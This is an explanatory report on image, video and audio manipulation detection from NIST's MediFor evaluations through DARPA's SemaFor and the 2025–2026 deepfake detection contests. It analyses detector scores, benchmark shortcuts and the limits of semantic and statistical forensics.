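In 2020, twelve teams entered 82 image detectors. The highest AUC was 0.814, from Mayachitra, a company in Santa Barbara, California. Its researchers describe the method in *Holistic Image Manipulation Detection using Pixel Cooccurrence Matrices* (Nataraj, Goebel and colleagues, 2021) and call it the top performer, which NIST's results confirm. The software counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels. With 256 possible values, the counts fill a 256 × 256 grid. The software makes one grid for horizontal neighbours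 and one for vertical neighbours in each of the three colour channels, then passes all six to a neural network. Because the grids are always the same size, the network can handle pictures of any size without resizing them, which would disturb the traces of manipulation.

Nataraj and colleagues report an AUC above 0.99 on the development images, including the tenth held out for validation. On the 2020 test, the same approach reached 0.77, and it reached 0.81 only after they added more than 37,000 test images from earlier years to the training data. The AUC probably fell from 0.99 because the development images were similar to one another, since a random split can put versions of the same photograph in both the training and validation sets.

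The runner-up, from Purdue and the Politecnico di Milano, had an AUC of 0.81 and detected 43.6% of manipulated images at a 5% false alarm rate. NIST also let systems skip images to which their method did not apply. Another version of the Purdue entry reached an AUC of 0.855 under this option, but on only 63% of the images.

The best scores for the main tasks were as follows:

| Task | Measure | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
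|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detection | AUC | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Image localization | MCC | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Video detection, without metadata | AUC | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Camera verification, images | AUC | – | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Event verification | AUC | – | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Image detection did not improve between 2018 and 2020 by these figures, although the 2020 test may have been harder. The best localization entry in 2020 was a version of Noiseprint.

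Video detection seems to have improved dramatically, with an AUC of 0.92, but that figure is misleading on its own. At a 5% false alarm rate, the same system caught only 26.9% of manipulated videos, a smaller share than image detectors with a much lower AUC caught. It scored most manipulated videos above most genuine ones, but enough genuine videos scored very high that a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 5% missed most of the manipulated videos.

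When systems could also read the file's metadata, an entry listed as UNIFI, probably from the University of Florence, reached an AUC of 0.987 and caught 93.9% of the fakes. It probably detected them because editing programs write video files differently from cameras. Those differences are of little use once a social network has rewritten the file. Systems still could barely mark which part of a video had changed. The best average MCC was 0.003, though one system scored 0.908 on a single clip.

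Some of the image results suggest that detectors were often responding to harmless processing. Of the 24 operations that NIST compared in 2020, changes to exposure and hue were the easiest to detect, and splices ranked 22nd. Mayachitra's detector had an AUC of 0.93 on manipulated images that had gone through simulated or real social media processing, but 0.73 on spliced images. In a special study of compression, detectors did best on the most heavily compressed fakes.

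Detectors scored 0.93 and above on fakes that had gone through a social network, even though compression destroys the traces of a splice. NIST's genuine images were camera originals, so a detector could score well by recognizing the network's compression, which only the fakes had. An analyst who collects pictures from social media would find that compression in the genuine ones too, so these scores probably do not carry over to that setting.

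### OpenMFC and NIST16

By August 2020, NIST had released its 2017 and 2018 datasets to more than 250 people at 145 organizations. MediFor's last evaluation was over, and NIST wanted to make more use of the data. That month, in *Open Media Forensics Challenge 2020*, Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020) cited the best image AUC of 0.81 as evidence that media forensics was "still not a solved problem". They proposed a free public contest, OpenMFC, with a leaderboard and no funding for entrants. According to Guan and colleagues, more than 300 people at 150 organizations were using the MediFor datasets by July 2021.

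OpenMFC has finished, according to a notice on its website, NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge*. The last workshop on its schedule took place in November 2023, and the last leaderboard entries date from June 2024. Only two teams appear in the main image contest, and none appear in the one for general video manipulation.

Mayachitra submitted the top image entry in June 2021, with an AUC of 0.994. The other team's best was 0.616. But OpenMFC reused the 2019 test images, and Mayachitra had already trained its 2020 detector on those images and their answers. The rules allowed entrants to train on any data they could lawfully use. If the 2021 entry was also trained on those images, as it probably was, its score is almost no evidence of how well it would do on new pictures. The deepfake contests reused the small GAN sets of 2018, and the best AUC was 0.69 for images and 0.82 for videos.

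The 2016 set, which researchers call NIST16, is the oldest MediFor dataset and has lasted longest as a benchmark. NIST made it for the program's kickoff, before the Journaling Tool was in use. It has about 1,100 images, and each fake contains one major manipulation, either a clone, a removal or a splice. It is also the easiest to obtain. Anyone who opened an account on the OpenMFC site could download it, while the 2017 and 2018 sets required signed agreements.

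Researchers still report results on NIST16. Wizwand's *Image Manipulation Detection and Localization on NIST 16*, a page that collects published scores, had entries from January 2026. The highest pixel-level F1 score listed was 0.292, for the 2022 method MVSS-Net. The University of Maryland's two-stream detector had reached 0.722 in 2018, but only after fine-tuning on part of the dataset. The methods on Wizwand's list probably trained on other collections, which would account for much of the difference.

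## From Media Forensics to Semantic Forensics, 2019–2026

DARPA announced MediFor's successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), on 23 August 2019, about a year before NIST reported the last MediFor scores. Matt Turek, who was already managing MediFor, also took charge of the new program. SemaFor's name refers to checks that compare what a picture shows with information from elsewhere.

### The argument from semantic errors

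In its notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), DARPA conceded that detectors that look for statistical traces, such as camera noise, had been successful. But it thought they were "quickly becoming insufficient", because a forger could often fool them with a little more data, computing power or programming. Generators learned from examples what pictures tend to look like, but they often got wrong how the parts should fit together, as in DARPA's example of a GAN-generated face with mismatched earrings. A forger would have to get every such detail right, because a defender needed to find only one or a few errors.

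The idea was already around during MediFor. Will Knight's 2018 article on the program described logical inconsistencies, such as the wrong weather for the date, as the hardest clues to check automatically and probably the hardest for forgers to defeat.

The defender has an advantage only while generators make errors fairly often and the checks are very reliable. As a rough illustration, suppose a fake news story contains 20 details that software can check, and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 20 right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so 64% of these fakes contain at least one error. If the generator improves to 99.5% per detail, only about 10% do. If each check has a false alarm rate of 1%, then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of genuine stories fail at least one. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a slide presentation, Turek (2019)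 asked prospective applicants to explain how their software would recognize a conflict that came from its own misreading of a picture or text.

Accounts differ on how firmly DARPA turned away from the older methods. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA posts presolicitation notice for semantic media detection concepts* (2019) reported that the agency would not accept proposals that used sensor noise patterns and fingerprints. DARPA's own *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) was less categorical, stating that the program "primarily" sought to move beyond such patterns because a skilled adversary could mask them fairly easily. DARPA did not exclude statistical methods in general. Its budget request for fiscal year 2025, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, described SemaFor as developing "semantic and statistical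 analysis algorithms".

### Who made it, and was it malicious?

MediFor had worked on images and video. SemaFor added text and audio, and aimed to develop software that could compare all four within one item, such as a news story with pictures and a clip. Besides detection, it added attribution, which means determining whether an item comes from the person or organization it names, and characterization, which means determining whether someone falsified it for a malicious purpose. In DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), Turek explained that characterization was needed because film studios manipulate pictures all the time and an analyst has no need to investigate their work.

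Turek's slides give an invented example. A story by Bob Smith of "NewsWire" reports that a "vast, violent group" gathered at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts in Social Security. In the audio, a speaker welcomes everyone on "this beautiful spring day" and the crowd cheers. The software would find that the text, sound and pictures all indicate a protest, but that nothing outside the text supports the word "violent". For attribution, it would flag that Smith covers technology, that the vocabulary suggests another author, and that NewsWire normally uses images differently. It would characterize the story as malicious because of the number of conflicts, the unsupported word and the false credit to a trusted news organization.

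That last step is the least reliable because intent is hard to infer from a finished item. A hurried reporter could produce several of the same conflicts without meaning to deceive anyone.

Turek set numerical targets for three phases lasting 18, 18 and 12 months. For detection, the software had to catch 80% of falsified items at a 10% false alarm rate in the first phase, 85% at 8% in the second and 90% at 5% in the third. The final target was nearly double the 47% that the best image detector in MediFor's 2018 test caught at the same false alarm rate, and it applied to more complicated material. Attribution had the same targets. For ranking items by how malicious they were, the required accuracy rose from 70% to 85%.

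### The teams

DARPA (2021) announced the teams in March 2021, although some contracts were older. SAM Daily's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024) dates the contract with Systems & Technology Research, a Massachusetts company, to August 2020.

Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley led the four groups that built the algorithms for detection, attribution and characterization. Kitware, Purdue and SRI had also led teams in MediFor, where Berkeley had worked with Kitware. DARPA said the detection work would draw on MediFor's research. One likely example is the software that models how a particular public figure moves their head and face, which GovCIO Media lists among the results of DARPA's work on deepfakes.

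Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories was responsible for combining the groups' scores and evidence into one prototype with explanations that an analyst could follow. Five other organizations, including Systems & Technology Research, studied what forgers might do next. Google, working with the reseller Carahsoft, advised on threats to large internet platforms, and NVIDIA supplied media generators. New York University, which had entered video detectors in MediFor's tests, provided links to the media industry. Accenture Federal Services assessed how SemaFor might serve the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

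PAR Government again made the test data, but it also ran the evaluations, which made the program harder to judge from outside. NIST had published MediFor's scores in detail. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) points out that only SemaFor's performers could take part in that program's evaluations. DARPA's announcements at the end of the program give no detection rates, so they do not show whether any team reached 90% at 5%.

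### Farid and Turek on the arms race

Hany Farid predicted in 2018 that, in principle, the adversary would always win, but he still expected good forensics to make forgery harder. Turek took a similar position, describing a "cat-and-mouse game" in KQED's *AI is making it more difficult than ever to spot a fake* and saying that each additional way to debunk a picture put more burden on the manipulator.

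Turek made his comparison with spam filters about three years after Farid's remark, and not in direct reply to it. He told GovCIO Media that technical tools "don't solve the entirety of the problem" and that society also needed policy and a more sceptical public. Neither man, then, expected a detector that forgers could not beat, and both positions depend on whether beating one continues to take substantial resources.

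*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), which draws on discussions among researchers, technology platforms, media organizations and civil society groups, describes a trade-off in which detection becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible. Turek, however, thought that making the tools widely available was in the government's interest. DARPA's rules allowed a compromise. Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* reported that contractors could release a basic algorithm, but that DARPA might restrict it once someone had trained it for a particular military or government purpose.

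### From research to use

By March 2024, SemaFor was in its last phase under a new manager, Wil Corvey, and DARPA declared the technology ready for others to adopt (*Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition*, 2024). The agency counted "hundreds of analytics and methods" from its two programs. It also opened a public catalog of open-source tools. According to Notebookcheck, the catalog had 19 components at launch, including tools for detecting machine-written posts and fake recordings of President Biden.

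DARPA also began an open contest, the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluation (AI FORCE), with new tasks planned every four weeks. Entrants first had to distinguish AI-generated images from authentic ones, including authentic images edited by ordinary means. Challenge 3 covered attributing synthetic talking-head videos, and Challenge 4 covered detecting synthetic audio.

SemaFor ended in September 2024. The following March, DARPA announced in *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) that the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, would take over AI FORCE. In May 2025, DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office gave a contract to Aptima, which describes itself as SemaFor's test and evaluation lead (Aptima, 2025). Aptima's task is to find markets for the tools, build prototypes that work outside military settings and recruit partners. Biometric Update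 suggested newsrooms, election offices and social media moderation as possible customers, but named no buyer.

There is also little evidence of government use. In 2021 Turek said that DARPA was working with parts of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement and the Department of Health and Human Services. In 2025 DARPA said it was transferring the technology to the government, but did not name an agency that had adopted it. The Pentagon has also looked beyond the teams DARPA announced in 2021. Its Defense Innovation Unit has a prototype contract with another company, Hive, according to Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026). Army Times' *ROTC students are helping the military defend against AI deepfakes* (2025) reported that cadets at Syracuse University help a laboratory make fake news reports, which are used to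 develop detection tools for the US military and other users.

In his Breaking Defense opinion piece, the analyst Mark Ginsberg objects to the whole approach. He argues that hostile states can plant propaganda in the data that AI models learn from, so an analyst who asks such a model for a summary may get a slanted answer that contains no fake picture for a detector to find. This is a fair point about priorities, but fake pictures are still just as much of a problem.

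NIST has returned to the subject with a program for forensic examiners. Its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, describes a planned kit of sample data and scoring software to help examiners learn to test detectors themselves. NIST wants them to test detectors trained on older fakes on both older and newer ones, including compressed and low-quality evidence. The US government's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning the work into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

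### Do generators still make the errors?

The GANs of 2019 produced flaws such as mismatched earrings, but newer generators make far fewer obvious mistakes. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, write that generated video increasingly defeats the traditional semantic checks. In a 2026 article on the University at Buffalo website, Siwei Lyu, whose detector once relied on missing blinks, described synthetic people as nearly indistinguishable from real ones and expected deepfakes to move toward real-time generation.

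The best recent measurement of how well people spot generated video comes from Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, had an AI model describe each scene, and gave the descriptions to seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. This produced 2,420 fakes that resembled the real clips in content. Viewers, who watched without sound, identified 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other recent collections.

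Shykula and colleagues call the viewers' 52.6% detection rate for fake videos near chance, which is a little too pessimistic. The same viewers identified 76.0% of the real clips correctly, so they flagged 24% of genuine videos as fake. Someone guessing would flag real and fake videos at the same rate. The viewers evidently noticed something in many of the fakes, though not reliably enough to depend on.

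The clips also last only five seconds and show one person talking, so a viewer has few details to check. A long video of a named place on a named date has many more, and a generator can produce a flawless image of a street that doesn't match the real one. Visible mistakes have therefore become a less reliable sign of manipulation than DARPA argued, while conflicts with outside facts remain a better one. Checking those facts takes reliable records and, often, a person who knows where to look.

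### Detectors on the deepfakes of 2024

Researchers usually test detectors on datasets made in a laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) used fakes that had circulated online. Its 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from social media and users of a detection platform, and covered 88 websites and 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and models trained on part of the new dataset did better, but were still less accurate than trained forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that developers should keep updating detectors, noting that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that the measured accuracy of these systems was well below what vendors advertised.

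One explanation is that detectors learn shortcuts, as MediFor's probably did with social media compression in 2020. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress since 2020 to such shortcuts.

DF26 shows how far detector performance can fall on newer fakes. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. Their AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on a more recent collection of face swaps and animated faces, but from 0.440 to 0.697 on DF26. The detector that had scored 0.943 dropped to 0.498, about chance. On the commercial generators alone it scored 0.345, meaning that it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than the fakes themselves. But these detectors were trained on faces pasted or altered within real footage, and DF26 contains scenes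 that are synthetic throughout. The test is therefore strong evidence against relying on an old detector, but much weaker evidence about what a new one could do.

### The case for newer detectors

Two contests that the Digital Safety Research Institute helped run in 2025 give a more favourable picture. Both used sequestered evaluation, as MediFor had. In the video contest, detectors from 12 teams had to distinguish the output of 13 generators from real footage drawn from 21 kinds of source, including dashcams and talk shows. The University of Naples group, which had built Noiseprint under MediFor, came first with an AUC of 0.93. The Politecnico di Milano, which had been part of Purdue's MediFor team, followed with 0.92. A baseline detector trained on older generators scored 0.74.

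The leading entries detected fakes from generators they had not trained on. A team at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea trained on fakes from a single generator and still reached 0.88 across the test. Several teams used autoencoding, in which a genuine image is passed through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures. The rebuilt image looks the same as the original but carries the generator's traces, so a detector trained on such pairs cannot rely on differences in content. This is statistical detection, which DARPA had expected to become insufficient, and it worked well on unaltered video in this contest.

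Ordinary processing reduced detection performance much more. When the organizers compressed, blurred, resized or otherwise altered both real and synthetic clips, the Naples entry's AUC fell to 0.82. Common H.264 compression lowered the five leading teams' average AUC from 0.88 to 0.77, and filming the video off a screen lowered it to 0.62. The screen recordings mainly caused the detectors to misclassify genuine videos as synthetic.

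The audio contest used 13 speech generators. Its organizers adjusted the difficulty so that two detectors from SemaFor would each score 0.83 in balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of fake and genuine clips identified correctly. The team from the Politecnico di Milano scored 0.87, and no other team in the top five scored above 0.77. In the harder rounds, the organizers compressed the synthetic clips or "laundered" them by adding car noise or echo, or by playing them aloud and re-recording them.

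The winning entries made these decisions at the thresholds their makers had chosen:

| Contest and winner | Condition of the fakes | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Milan | Unaltered | 79% | 5% |
| Speech, Milan | Compressed or resampled | 67% | 7% |
| Speech, Milan | Laundered | 39% | 8% |
| Video, Naples | Unaltered | 84% | 12% |
| Video, Naples | Processed | 66% | 18% |

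None of these results reaches SemaFor's final target of 90% at 5%, although the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. The video detector would also be hard to use on a large scale. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, a detector with the Naples entry's rates on unaltered clips would flag 84 of the fakes and 1,188 genuine videos, so about one flag in 15 would be correct. A platform with millions of uploads would need a false alarm rate below 1%, and Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no entry could operate at such a rate.

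Detection is more promising when someone has already flagged a suspicious item and an expert has time to examine it. Farid works this way. Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, describes him checking shadows, reflections and the physics of a scene, though AI-generated fakes increasingly challenge these methods too.

In June 2026 the New York Times published a profile of Farid, which the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) excerpted. Farid agreed with a student who said that creating deepfakes was easy, cheap, fast and reliable, while detecting them was costly and difficult. Asked whether a solution was near, he answered, "We're pretty screwed", though according to the profile he still believed there were solutions.
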